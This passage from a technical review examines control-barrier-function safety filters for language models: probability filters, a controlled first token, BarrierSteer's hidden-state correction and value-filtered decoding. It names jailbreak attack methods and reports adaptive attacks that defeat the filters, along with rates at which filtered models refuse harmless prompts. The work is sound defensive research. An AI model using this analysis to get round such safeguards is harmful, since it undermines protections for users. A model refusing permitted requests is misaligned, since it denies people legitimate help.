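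The naturalness gap is 0.13 at K = 2, but only about 0.02 to 0.03 at K = 4 and K = 5, which is small enough to be noise. Step 4 may also have helped the barrier filter, since favouring blocks the model assigns higher probability tends to produce more conventional text. All the values are well above the 0.375 the unfiltered model scored in the first test, so the two tables may not share a scale. Comparing them therefore doesn't show whether blocks read better than single tokens.

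Best-of-K took at least about twice as long as the barrier filter in every comparison, even though it samples exactly K blocks at each step and the filter samples at least K. The most likely explanation is that the researchers implemented the two methods differently.

### More than one filter

Miyaoka and Inoue argue that a filter is easier to change than a trained model. If the requirements turn out to be wrong, an operator can switch the filter off and revise it while the service keeps running. In *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka applied the method to a different goal, keeping Llama 3 8B on topic, and report that it worked with both neutral and disruptive prompts.

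An operator could also combine filters, for example one for readability by children and one for positive tone. A token then has to pass both. If each filter alone allows 60% of the probability, the two together may allow anything from 20% to 60%, which means a change of between 1.61 and 0.51 from the original distribution. If each allows less than half, it's possible that no token passes both, even though either filter would work alone. The order of the filters doesn't matter when each checks the full vocabulary, but it can matter with truncation. If the first filter passes on only 30 tokens, the second has to choose from those and may reject them all.

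## 2025 to October 2026: controlling the first token inside a continuous-time transformer

Miyaoka and Inoue filter the next-token probabilities after the model has computed them. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) propose intervening while the network is still computing. They put one extra token in front of the prompt, and a controller changes that token's internal representation from layer to layer so that the network predicts a harmless next token.

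They claim that controlling this single token is enough to prevent toxic output for almost any choice of the network's attention weights. The paper has no numerical test and leaves the design of the controller to later work. In October 2026, Singh, Singh and colleagues designed a controller for the same model and simulated it with two tokens (*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*).

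### Layers as time

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention moves each vector in a direction that depends on a weighted average of the others, with larger weights for tokens that match it better. A feedforward block then adjusts each vector separately. After each update, a normalization step rescales the vector. In Silvestre and colleagues' model, this step returns the vector to the surface of a fixed ellipsoid, a stretched sphere.

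If each layer moves the vectors only slightly, the series of small jumps resembles smooth motion, and depth in the network can play the role of time. For n tokens with vectors y₁ to yₙ, the model is

ẏ₁ = u
ẏᵢ = attentionᵢ(t, y₁, …, yₙ) + feedforward(t, yᵢ), for i = 2, …, n

The dot means the rate of change with depth. A projection, omitted here, keeps every vector on the ellipsoid. The controller can freely choose the control input u, which is the velocity of the first vector. Silvestre and colleagues compare this to prefixing, where an operator adds fixed text before the prompt to discourage toxic answers.

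In their survey, Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain when layers behave like a differential equation, using a simpler network whose layers each add a small correction to the current state. Euler's method solves differential equations numerically in the same way. With enough layers and small enough steps, the error falls below any tolerance. But a trained model has a fixed number of layers, such as 32 in Llama 3 8B, and ordinary training doesn't require the steps between them to be small.

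Silvestre and colleagues' model is still more realistic than most of its kind because it avoids three of the usual simplifications listed in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (Altafini, 2026): leaving out the feedforward block, allowing only one set of attention weights per layer, and giving every layer the same weights.

The first token may also be a good one to control. Many language models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. According to the survey, the first token's motion then determines the whole system's long-run behavior. *Consensus Is All You Get* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada, 2025) proves under several sets of assumptions that attention makes all the token vectors converge to each other. The survey illustrates this convergence with its own opening sentence, which was passed repeatedly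 through GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. After four passes, the output was the word "The" repeated.

So the first token can have a large influence if the network is deep enough. But the useful part of the computation ends long before this collapse, and a controller has to take effect during that part.

### A new trajectory for every token

Time in this model runs from the first layer to the last within one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. At the end of the pass, the network uses the last vector, yₙ, to predict the next token, and the next pass starts at the first layer with n + 1 vectors.

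The barrier score for one pass is

h = c − q(yₙ)

where q is a toxicity rating and c is the highest rating allowed. The classifier behind q takes the prompt and the current yₙ, and rates the text that would result from appending the token that yₙ predicts. If h stays at zero or above throughout the pass, the predicted token keeps the toxicity of the text at or below c.

The guarantee applies to a single pass and doesn't yet extend to a whole answer. When the state is the prefix, the text at the end of one decoding step is also the text at the start of the next, so the induction proof can continue from token to token. Here, each new token changes the text, so the next pass starts from new input vectors, with a different last token and a different function q. Every pass has to meet the theorem's starting conditions again, and Silvestre and colleagues don't show that a safe pass leads to another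 safe start. If the conditions fail for the 40th token, the guarantee doesn't cover that token, which then stays in the prompt for all later passes.

The starting conditions are also hard to interpret. At depth zero, yₙ represents the last word of the prompt and has not been through any layer, yet the classifier treats it as a prediction of the next word.

Another difficulty is that yₙ produces a probability distribution, not a single token. The theory requires q to have continuous second derivatives. A classifier that rates only the most probable token doesn't meet this requirement, because its rating stays constant until another token becomes the most probable and then jumps. Silvestre and colleagues suggest replacing such a classifier with a smooth approximation. A natural choice is the average toxicity over all possible next tokens, but the sampler may still draw a toxic token, as it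 may when the barrier condition is required only on average.

### Why the input acts at second order

Suppose a car is approaching a wall, the score is the distance D to the wall, and the input is the braking force. Braking immediately changes the car's acceleration, but D and the speed v at which it shrinks change only over time. The input therefore first appears in the second derivative of the score, so control theorists say that the score has relative degree two.

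The first token affects the toxicity score in the same delayed way. The input u sets the velocity of y₁, which changes the position of y₁ gradually. Attention makes the velocity of yₙ depend on that position, and the motion of yₙ changes the score. The usual barrier condition, ḣ ≥ −κh for some positive number κ, doesn't contain u, so no choice of u can enforce it directly.

The standard solution is to define a second score that includes the rate of change:

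h₁ = ḣ + κh

The paper allows other increasing functions in place of κh. For the car, ḣ = −v, so h₁ = κD − v. With κ = 1/τ, this is the time-gap score D − τv from the cruise-control example, divided by τ. As long as h₁ is at least zero, ḣ is at least −κh, so the original score h stays non-negative.

The filter now has to keep h₁ from becoming negative, which the input can influence. The rate of change of h₁ has the form A + B·u, where A is the rate if the first token stood still and the vector B gives the effect of moving it in each direction. The filter requires

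A + B·u ≥ −κ₁h₁

where κ₁ is another positive number. This condition is linear in u, and Silvestre and colleagues expect the filter to add relatively little computation for that reason. But decoders normally save intermediate results for the earlier tokens and reuse them in the next pass. If the first token takes a different path each time, the other tokens' saved results are out of date and the network has to compute them again.

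The proof works only if h and h₁ are both at least zero at the start, so the guarantee doesn't cover a prompt whose score is safe but falling too fast.

### What "almost every" choice of weights means

If B is zero, the input has no effect on h₁ at that moment. B is zero where the toxicity rating is flat in every direction, but Silvestre and colleagues rule this out except well inside the safe set. B can also be zero where moving the first vector doesn't change the last vector's velocity in any direction that affects the rating. They prove that, at any fixed state and depth, almost every choice of attention weights gives the first token full control over the last vector's velocity.

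The proof uses a matrix that describes how attention's output at the last token changes with the first vector. The matrix's determinant is an analytic function of the weights, meaning a power series represents it near every point. The determinant is positive for some weights, so it isn't zero everywhere, and the zeros of such an analytic function have zero volume. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore give a nonzero determinant with probability 1.

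However, even if almost every set of weights works at any given state, there may be no set that works at every state. Similarly, a line drawn at random will almost certainly not point in a direction chosen beforehand, even though every line points in some direction.

With all the other vectors fixed, h₁ is a smooth function of the first vector on a closed surface, so it has a maximum. At that point, no small movement of the first vector changes h₁ to first order, so B = 0 for any weights. If any position of the first vector makes h₁ non-negative, h₁ is also non-negative at its maximum, so that point lies inside the set that the filter is supposed to protect. The main theorem assumes full control at every state in that set, which is therefore impossible.

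A small example shows the practical consequence. Let two vectors move on a circle, with the last token at an angle φ from a safe direction and the first at an angle θ. With uniform attention and the simplest value matrix (the identity), and leaving out a scaling constant, the first token pulls the last one towards itself at the rate

φ̇ = ½ sin(θ − φ)

The first token's pull on the last token is strongest, at 0.5, when the two are at right angles. At that angle, moving the first token slightly in either direction barely changes the pull. If the feedforward block pushes the last token away from the safe direction at a rate of at least 0.6, the last token moves away at 0.1 or faster, wherever the first token is and however quickly the controller moves it.

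A small change to the attention weights wouldn't fix this, because the maximum pull would still be close to 0.5. The paper's main corollary, that a suitable toxicity score is a second-order barrier function for almost every choice of attention weights, is therefore false as stated. The result holds only locally, while the vectors stay in a region where the input has enough influence.

Singh and colleagues adopt this local version. They note that the result about weights applies to one state at a time, so they require a separate check for each trained model. But the check they propose, a nonzero determinant throughout the region, isn't sufficient. In the circle example with the tokens at right angles, the determinant is 1/8, yet B is zero. Moving the first token changes its pull only in the direction perpendicular to the circle at the last token, and normalization cancels that change. A valid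 check would have to consider only movements along the surface.

### A penalty that grows near a margin

Singh and colleagues are mainly concerned that an ordinary barrier filter lets the score approach zero. A text at the edge of the safe set leaves no room for error in the classifier or the controller. They therefore design a filter with a margin m and a higher target d. It keeps the score above m and raises it to d if it starts lower.

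The filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without bound as the score approaches the margin. Their simulation uses

V(h) = ln( h / (h − m) )

The penalty can't fall all the way to zero, because that would require an infinite score, and h can never exceed c. Singh and colleagues instead require V to fall towards its value at the target, V(d), at a rate of at least β times the remaining difference. By the chain rule, this is the same as requiring

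ḣ ≥ w(h), where w(h) = β (V(h) − V(d)) / |V′(h)|

When the score is below the target, w is positive and the score has to rise, but once it is above the target, w is negative and the score may fall. The filter applies the second-order method again, with ḣ − w(h) in place of h₁.

For a proposed input u₀, let R be the required rate of change of h₁. The closest input that meets the requirement is

u = u₀ + max( 0, (R − A − B·u₀) / ‖B‖² ) B

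Suppose the proposal falls short by 0.6. If B is the single number 2, the correction is 0.3, but if B is 0.02, the correction is 30. The method sets no limit on the input, and if the hardware or the model imposes one, the condition may be impossible to satisfy.

Under these assumptions, the score satisfies

h(t) ≥ min( h(0), d )

for as long as the vectors remain in the region where B is not zero. A trajectory that starts at a score of 0.2 with a target of 0.3 never falls below 0.2, and one that starts at 0.4 never falls below 0.3.

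The initial score must be above m, and its initial rate of change must be at least w(h(0)). An operator can check both before generating a token, but Singh and colleagues don't say what to do with prompts that fail.

A margin is useful when the filter relies on an approximate classifier. If a smooth substitute never differs from the original classifier by more than 0.05, and the filter keeps the substitute's score at 0.1 or above, the original score is at least 0.05. The 0.05 error bound has to hold everywhere the vectors might go, as with errors in an estimated value function.

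### An ordinary barrier can have a margin too

It is easy to give an ordinary barrier filter the same floor. Replace h by h − d, so that the condition becomes

ḣ ≥ −κ(h − d)

If the score starts at or above d, it stays at or above d. If it starts below d, the gap at time t is at most e^(−κt) times the initial gap, so the score never falls below its initial value. Again, h(t) ≥ min(h(0), d). Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, had also extended ordinary barrier functions to systems whose dynamics differ from the model.

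The penalty does change how quickly the score has to recover. The table gives the minimum rate of change for the simulation's settings (m = 0.1, d = 0.3 and β = 2), next to ordinary barriers with κ = 1:

| Score h | Penalty V | Barrier Lyapunov filter | Ordinary barrier | Ordinary barrier shifted to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 4.62 | 0.009 | −0.101 | 0.199 |
| 0.11 | 2.40 | 0.044 | −0.110 | 0.190 |
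| 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.104 | −0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.115 | −0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.300 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.283 | −0.400 | −0.100 |

The required recovery rate falls to zero at the margin, even though the penalty becomes infinite there. The slope of the penalty grows even faster than the penalty itself, so a very small rise in the score reduces the penalty at the required rate. The shifted barrier instead requires the fastest recovery where the score is lowest. A faster recovery is harder to achieve, so whether this is an advantage depends on how much control the first token has.

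### How much disturbance the filter tolerates

Singh and colleagues also consider input errors, where the first token receives the controller's chosen u plus an unknown disturbance of size up to δ. Let L be the maximum size of B in the region. The disturbance can then alter the rate of change of h₁ by at most Lδ.

If the operator knows L and δ, adding Lδ to the required rate restores the original floor. Without that precaution, the floor drops, but it stays above the margin up to a certain disturbance. In the simulation's settings, the highest recovery rate that the filter ever demands is about 0.117, at a score near 0.185, and the budget is

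δ* = 0.117 / L

For a smaller disturbance, the new floor is the highest score at which w(h) = Lδ. For example, Lδ = 0.079 lowers the floor from 0.3 to 0.25. Above δ* there is no guaranteed floor.

The budget covers only disturbances to the first token's motion. An error in the model of attention or the feedforward block can directly change the last vector's velocity, and the input cannot cancel that change at the same moment. Singh and colleagues sketch an argument for this case but don't present it as a theorem. In an actual language model, such modelling errors may well matter more than inaccurate control of the first vector.

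### Two tokens on a circle

The simulation uses the smallest transformer in which one token can steer another, with two tokens on a circle and a single set of attention weights. There is no vocabulary and no text. The toxicity rating is 1 minus the cosine of the last token's angle from a fixed safe direction. With c = 0.5, the score is

h = cos φ − 0.5

so the last token is safe within 60 degrees of that direction. The margin of 0.1 is at about 53 degrees and the target of 0.3 at about 37.

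Singh and colleagues compared their filter with an ordinary second-order barrier filter in 150 trials, using only starting positions that met their conditions. Each filter corrected a proposed input of zero. The researchers recorded the lowest score in each trial, which they call the closest approach to the boundary.

| Measure | Ordinary barrier | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a negative score | 0% | 0% |
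| Trials with a score below the 0.1 margin | – | 1.3% |
| Median closest approach | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Mean closest approach | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Control effort (root mean square of the input) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

In the median trial, the last token came within about 5 degrees of the boundary with the ordinary filter and stayed about 27 degrees away with the new one. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it is also expected, because the ordinary filter enforces a floor of zero while the new one aims for 0.3. The experiment did not include an ordinary barrier shifted to 0.1 or 0.3, so it can't show whether the penalty itself helped.

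The larger clearance required about 56 times as much control effort. On a circle of radius 1, the input is an angular speed in radians, so 24.2 corresponds to almost four full turns per unit of time. Singh and colleagues attribute the extra effort to the margin and expect it mostly at low scores. Some of it may come from positions where B is close to zero, since the correction formula divides by the size of B and such positions must exist on the circle. Moving the first vector this fast could disrupt the other tokens in a language model, but a simulation without text can't measure that.

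In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues applied the worst disturbance they could construct within a limit δ, with 40 trials at each level. At δ = 0.10, the score became negative in 55% of trials with the ordinary filter and 18% with the new one. The new filter also broke its margin in 42% of trials. At δ = 0.20, the failure rates were 78% and 65%, a gap that could be due to chance with so few trials. The new filter did not include the extra allowance for disturbances, and they say the simulation does not confirm their theoretical budget.

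### From continuous proofs to separate steps

The theorem rules out margin breaches, but two of the 150 trials (1.3%) had one. The likely cause is that the simulation updates the input at intervals and holds it constant in between, while the theorem assumes continuous updates. Singh and colleagues have no proof for a controller that updates at intervals. They also suspect the intervals, because the required rate of change of h₁ varies very sharply near the margin, but they haven't yet tested this by repeating the trials with shorter steps.

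The first-order condition ḣ ≥ −κh shows how a step can break a continuous guarantee. In continuous time, a score that falls as fast as this condition allows approaches zero without crossing it. If its rate of change stays fixed for a step of length Δt, the new score is

h(k+1) = (1 − κΔt) h(k)

This is the discrete-time barrier condition holding with equality, with a decay factor of γ = 1 − κΔt. With κ = 3 and Δt = 0.1, γ is 0.7 and a positive score stays positive. If Δt is 0.5 instead, γ is −0.5, so a score of 0.4 drops to −0.2 in one step.

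A researcher can shorten the steps in a simulation, but the layers of an existing transformer fix the step size. Separate layers also make the delay between the first token and the last more noticeable. An input at one layer changes the first token's vector at the next layer, but changes the last token's vector only at the layer after that. An input at the final layer therefore comes too late to affect the next predicted token.

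Researchers have already extended convergence results from continuous time to separate layers. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) shows that its theorems on how token vectors group together also hold for separate layers if the steps are small enough. Altafini analyses separate layers directly and finds much the same long-run behaviour as in continuous time. He also ran his simplified model with the trained weights of ALBERT, a language model whose layers all share the same weights, and the vectors converged as predicted. Neither Silvestre and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues extend their safety results to separate layers.

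One could apply the discrete-time barrier condition to the layers directly. The filter would then have to predict the score two layers ahead, through attention and two rounds of normalization, and the result would no longer be linear in the input. Instead of using the simple correction formula, the filter would have to solve the kind of nonlinear program that discrete-time filters for robots solve.

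Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the idealized model and its toxicity score, not to a deployed language model. They leave to future work a test on a trained model such as GPT-2, limits on the input, and a proof for stepwise updates. Other researchers had already tried learned barriers on trained models in February 2026, using them to correct hidden states during decoding.

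## February 2026: barrier constraints on hidden states during decoding

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) corrects the newest token's vector at one layer each time the model generates a token. Miyaoka and Inoue's filter instead changes the next-token probabilities, and the controller that Silvestre and colleagues proposed moves the first token's vector from layer to layer. Tran, Verma and colleagues learned the barrier functions from data and, unlike Silvestre and colleagues, tested their method on trained language models.

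### A classifier on layer 20

The system state is the newest token's vector, or hidden state, at layer 20. Llama-2-7B, one of the models tested, has 32 layers. The vector has 1,536 numbers in the smallest model. Through attention, it reflects the whole text so far. Below, a(k) is this vector at decoding step k, and h(a) is its barrier score.

The training data come from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and attack methods. Tran and colleagues give the model attacked versions of 320 requests, and a separate classifier labels each answer safe or unsafe. Every hidden state in an answer gets that answer's label, which yields about 2.75 million labelled vectors per model. As with FUDGE's prefix labels, the score can therefore be trained to predict harm before any harmful word appears.

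Four small neural networks, trained together, each map a hidden state to a single score. The training loss penalizes every negative score on a safe state. On an unsafe state, it penalizes the lowest score if that score is above −ε, a small negative number. A state therefore counts as safe when all four scores are at least zero.

This loss trains the sign of the score but barely constrains its size. FUDGE's classifier outputs a probability, but this score is not one, and a state that scores 2 is not necessarily twice as safe as a state that scores 1. So a rule that lets the score lose a tenth of its value per step does not correspond to a fixed change in risk.

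### The smallest vector that restores the condition

Tran and colleagues assume the simplest possible dynamics, ȧ = u, in which the controller sets the velocity of the hidden state directly. They treat one token as one unit of time. The model's own proposal is the movement it has just made:

u₀ = a(k) − a(k−1)

The filter looks for the closest u to u₀ that satisfies

g · u ≥ −α h

where g is the gradient of the score, the direction in which it rises fastest. Since moving by u changes the score by roughly g · u, this is a linear approximation of the discrete-time barrier condition with γ = 1 − α.

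To solve it, write u = u₀ + w, where w is the added vector. The condition becomes g · w ≥ s, with a shortfall of

s = −α h − g · u₀

If s is zero or negative, the proposal already passes and w is zero. Otherwise, split w into a part along g and a part at right angles to it. The second part contributes nothing to g · w and only makes w longer, so the shortest w points along g. Setting w = c g gives c‖g‖² = s, and therefore

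w = (max(0, s) / ‖g‖²) g

The filter replaces a(k) with a(k−1) + u₀ + w, which is a(k) + w, and the remaining layers continue from there.

The February version of the paper evaluates h and g at the previous state, a(k−1). The revised version evaluates them at the new state, a(k), and the two choices give different corrections. Take a hidden state with only two numbers and the score h(a) = a₁ + 2a₂ − 3, so that g = (1, 2) everywhere and ‖g‖² = 5. The previous state is (2, 1), with a score of 1. The model moves to (1, 0.5), with a score of −1, so u₀ = (−1, −0.5) and g · u₀ = −2. With α = 0.1:

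| | February version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Score used in the condition | 1 | −1 |
| Shortfall s | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Added vector w | (0.38, 0.76) | (0.42, 0.84) |
| Corrected state | (1.38, 1.26) | (1.42, 1.34) |
| Corrected score | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The February version brings the score to 0.9, exactly the floor that the discrete-time condition sets. The revised version overshoots it.

In both versions, the filter acts only when some score is negative. If the model had moved to (1.6, 0.8), with a score of 0.2, the filter would not have intervened, although the barrier condition with α = 0.1 requires at least 0.9. So inside the safe set, the rule is the one with γ = 0. α only affects how hard the filter pushes after a violation, and it pushes harder when α is larger.

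(The appendix prints the closed-form solution with a sign error. Taken literally, it would add nothing when the condition fails and push towards the unsafe side when the condition holds. The experimental results would be hard to explain if the code had the same error.)

### Several barriers at once

With several barriers, the corrected state has to satisfy one inequality for each. Tran and colleagues try three ways of handling this. The first solves the full quadratic program with every constraint, which is exact but slow. The second, Top-2, keeps only the two most violated constraints, for which a formula exists. The third merges all N scores into one:

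H = −(1/κ) ln( exp(−κh₁) + … + exp(−κh_N) )

and then applies the formula for a single constraint. H is a smooth stand-in for the lowest score. It never exceeds the lowest score, so H ≥ 0 implies that every barrier is satisfied, and it lies below it by at most ln(N)/κ. For scores of 0.5 and −0.2, H is −0.60 with κ = 1 and −0.20 with κ = 100. A small κ also spreads the correction over all the barriers, while a large κ aims it at the worst one.

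Merging is the default in the revised version, with κ = 100 for the four HarmBench barriers.

### What the theorem covers

In February, Tran and colleagues presented their theorem as a safety guarantee for the language model. It stated that if the first hidden state is in the safe set, every later one is too, and that a state that starts outside approaches the set exponentially. The revised theorem covers a single update. It states that the correction satisfies the condition for the merged score H, and that under "local assumptions" this preserves H ≥ 0 or shrinks a violation. Similarly, the ICLR 2026 abstract of *BarrierSteer* refers to "enforcing safety guarantees", while the ICML 2026 abstract makes the guarantees conditional on the barriers capturing the intended property.

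Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the modified hidden state may still be unsafe. If the previous and new states in the two-dimensional example both score −1, the new state falls 0.1 short of the required score, and the filter raises it to −0.9. This removes a tenth of the deficit because α = 0.1. An attack prompt may well put the state outside the safe set from the start.

The filter can also miss unsafe moves when the score is curved. Let h(a) = 1 − a₁² − a₂², so the safe set is a disc, and let the state move from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 1). The gradient at the starting point is (−1, 0), which is perpendicular to the movement, so the predicted change in the score is zero and the February condition is satisfied. The actual score falls from 0.75 to −0.25. The revised version would catch this case, but it can miss one where the score has dipped below zero and is rising again at a(k). There the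 gradient may already have a positive inner product with the movement, in which case the filter makes no correction. The proof rules out both problems by assuming that the condition holds along the whole path, but the filter checks it at only one point.

Taking several smaller steps would follow a curved score more closely. *ODESteer*, presented at ICLR 2026, uses a learned barrier function to guide the movement over several steps. It treats the usual method of adding one fixed vector as a rough, single-step solution of a differential equation. Tran and colleagues point out that *ODESteer* uses the barrier function to choose a direction but doesn't require any step to satisfy a constraint.

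The theorem guarantees even less about later hidden states, because the assumed dynamics leave out how a transformer produces them. When the model starts on the next token, layers 1 to 20 compute a new vector from the text and their own earlier results. A correction to the output of layer 20 changes only the layers above it, so it can affect the next layer-20 state only by changing which token the model picks. The equation ȧ = u instead assumes that the correction persists in the state itself.

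### From a safe activation to a safe token

The corrected vector still has to pass through the remaining layers and softmax before the decoder picks a token. The barriers' training does not test whether a corrected vector leads to a harmless word. The classifier was trained on vectors that the model produced without correction, and a corrected vector may be unlike any of them.

Suppose the remaining layers do respond as intended, and the correction lowers an unsafe token's logit by 3 relative to every other token. If the token's probability was 10%, its odds shrink by a factor of e³, about 20, and its probability falls to 0.55%. No finite correction can reduce it to zero. If the same choice came up at each of 500 steps, the sampler would pick the unsafe token at least once in 94% of texts.

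The safety tests used greedy decoding, so they don't measure this risk. Even then, the most probable token can still be an unsafe one.

BarrierSteer also checks tokens later than Miyaoka and Inoue's filter, which scores each candidate before choosing one. BarrierSteer scores the text already written and then adjusts the odds for the next token, so it detects a bad token only after that token has become part of the text. An operator could catch bad tokens earlier by also scoring each candidate and masking those that fail, but this would require running the first 20 layers once per candidate.

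Tran and colleagues say that their method gives no worst-case guarantee about text, because no finite dataset can certify every possible hidden state and because later layers can produce unsafe text from a state that the barriers classify as safe.

### Results on HarmBench

The tests covered four instruction-tuned open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and 80 HarmBench requests that were not used in training. The nine attack methods, all meant to elicit harmful answers, were AutoDAN, AutoPrompt, DirectRequest, GBDA, GCG, HumanJailbreak, PAP, PEZ and UAT. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that ended in an answer the HarmBench classifier labeled harmful.

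The comparison included six other defences. Self-Reminder adds safety reminders to the prompt. Circuit Breaker trains a small set of extra weights that disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful answers. Activation addition computes the difference between the average safe and average unsafe hidden states and adds that fixed vector at every step. Directional ablation removes the component of the hidden state along the same vector. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction by training. SaP, a 2025 method by Chen, As and Krause, is the most similar to BarrierSteer. It learns 30 linear constraints and uses numerical optimization to search for an acceptable hidden state.

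Average attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Defence | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 51.2 | 6.1 | 23.9 |
| Self-Reminder | 12.9 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| Circuit Breaker | 9.9 | 30.2 | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| Activation addition | 19.0 | 51.3 | 6.5 | 19.1 |
| Directional ablation | 13.6 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 17.0 |
| ReFT-r1 | 12.3 | 37.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
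| SaP | 10.0 | 23.9 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| BarrierSteer | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

(For SaP on Gemma, the paper prints an average of 8.0, but the nine rates it lists average 10.0.)

BarrierSteer has the lowest rate on every model, by a wide margin on Ministral. However, the classifier that evaluated the answers also labelled the training data, so the barriers were trained to satisfy that classifier and may miss the same kinds of harm. A harm classifier would probably also pass a nonsensical answer, which is why the utility scores matter.

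Training runs also occasionally go badly, which the averages don't show. AutoDAN's mean success rate on Ministral over five runs is 6.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points. Those numbers are only possible if the method blocked every AutoDAN attempt in four runs and let through 32.5% in the other.

### Adaptive attacks, refusals and utility

Tran and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which optimize against the model while the filter is active. They measured refusals with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, general knowledge with MMLU and school mathematics with GSM8K. The results below are for the same filter settings as in the previous table, with the undefended model's score before each arrow:

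| Model | Adaptive attack success | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 53% | 32% | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 20% | 21% | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 43% | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 25% | 29% | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

Gemma's rate rises from 0% on the standard attacks to 53% under adaptive attack. Making the filter stronger didn't help, since the adaptive rate stayed between 53% and 73% at every value of α from 0.001 to 1. Tran and colleagues warn against reading near-zero rates on the standard attacks as absolute robustness.

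The models keep most of their utility except Qwen2, whose mathematics score falls by almost half. The barrier correction may not be the cause, because activation addition, directional ablation and SaP also leave Qwen2 with a score between 12 and 14, as does BarrierSteer at α = 0.001, where its correction is weakest. A difference in test setup between the undefended model and the others would explain this better than four methods doing the same damage. Gemma with the filter also scored within about one point of the original model on tests of instruction following, truthfulness and graduate-level science.

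These scores depend on choosing α well. The main results use 0.1 for three models and 0.01 for Qwen2. On Ministral, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increased refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 68% and cut the mathematics score from 62.6 to 10.3. On Qwen2, α = 1 reduced the standard attack rate to zero, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts and its MMLU score fell from 55.7 to 37.8.

### Against linear steering

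Activation addition hardly reduced the average attack success rate on three of the four models. One reason may be that a fixed vector suits some contexts and not others. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, describes a general puzzle in which the same vector, aimed at the same concept, works on one sample and fails on another. The Qwen2 results fit this description, since adding the vector cut AutoDAN's success rate from 27.5% to 7.5%, while GCG's rose from 47.5% to 51.3%.

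Unlike these methods, BarrierSteer decides when to act and computes a new direction each time. To separate the two effects, Tran and colleagues gave the linear methods BarrierSteer's detector, so that they acted only on states the barriers rated unsafe. On Gemma, the attack rate was 19.5% with no defence, 18.2% with activation addition, 12.5% with directional ablation and 0% with BarrierSteer. The detector therefore accounts for little of the gain. It is less clear how much comes from the direction and how much from the size of the push, because activation addition ran at a single strength while BarrierSteer's push grows with the shortfall.

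### Speed

On hidden states from unsafe answers, BarrierSteer took 6 milliseconds per token to compute the merged correction, while SaP, which runs 100 optimization steps, took 191. This 31-fold speed advantage fell to less than threefold over complete answers to the DirectRequest prompts, for which Qwen2 needed 35 seconds without a filter, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

The merging rule saves more time as the number of barriers grows. With 60 small barriers, the full quadratic program took 275 milliseconds per token, and the merged version took 9 milliseconds.

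### Fourteen barriers on one model

In a separate experiment on Qwen2, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 risk categories in WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful prompts. They tested the barriers on 1,120 new prompts from all the categories. Without a filter, 22.8% of the answers were harmful.

| Barriers | Neural networks | Linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 10.6% | 12.4% |
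| Quadratic program | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| Merged, κ = 0.01 | 0.9% | 2.9% |

Nonlinear barriers did better under every rule. A single neural barrier used alone left an average of only 4.7% harmful answers across all 14 categories, and the one trained on defamation left 3.0%. So these barriers seem to detect harm in general more than their own category. Combining them with Top-2 gave worse results than using any one of them alone.

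The best results with the merged score, H, also depend partly on an unusual setting, κ = 0.01, which makes H a poor approximation of the lowest individual score. With 14 barriers, H can lie as much as 264 below that score. Unless the individual scores run into the hundreds, H is far below zero even when every barrier is satisfied, and once any barrier is violated, the filter corrects as strongly as it would for a huge violation. With κ = 50, H closely matches the lowest score, but 7.6% of answers were harmful.

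A push of that size could easily damage ordinary answers. On Gemma with four barriers, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut the MMLU score from 71.0 to 44.3. The WildGuard runs also used α = 1, the strength at which Qwen2 refused about three-quarters of harmless prompts in the HarmBench experiment. The WildGuard results include only the rate of harmful answers, not refusals or utility.

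## 2025 and 2026: scores trained on unfinished text, and rollback

Miyaoka and Inoue's sentiment classifier was trained on complete texts but mostly had to rate fragments, and their filter had no fallback when it rejected every likely token. Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses both problems. Some methods train scores to predict how an unfinished answer will end. Others use rollback, which deletes recent text and lets the model try again from an earlier point.

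### A probe that predicts the ending

In value-filtered decoding, Einbinder and colleagues use a probe to estimate the value function, which is the probability that the finished answer will be safe. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input, so it needs far less compute than a second language model. This probe has three layers and outputs one number per token.

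For each dataset, the researchers sampled 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B judged each finished answer safe or unsafe, and the researchers labeled every token in the answer with that verdict, as in FUDGE. They agreed with Llama's verdicts on 91% of a balanced sample of 280 answers.

Because unsafe answers are rare, the training loss gives them a weight of 0.7 and safe answers a weight of 0.3. This improves detection but distorts the probabilities. With these weights alone, the best output for a prefix with a true 90% chance of ending safely is

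(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

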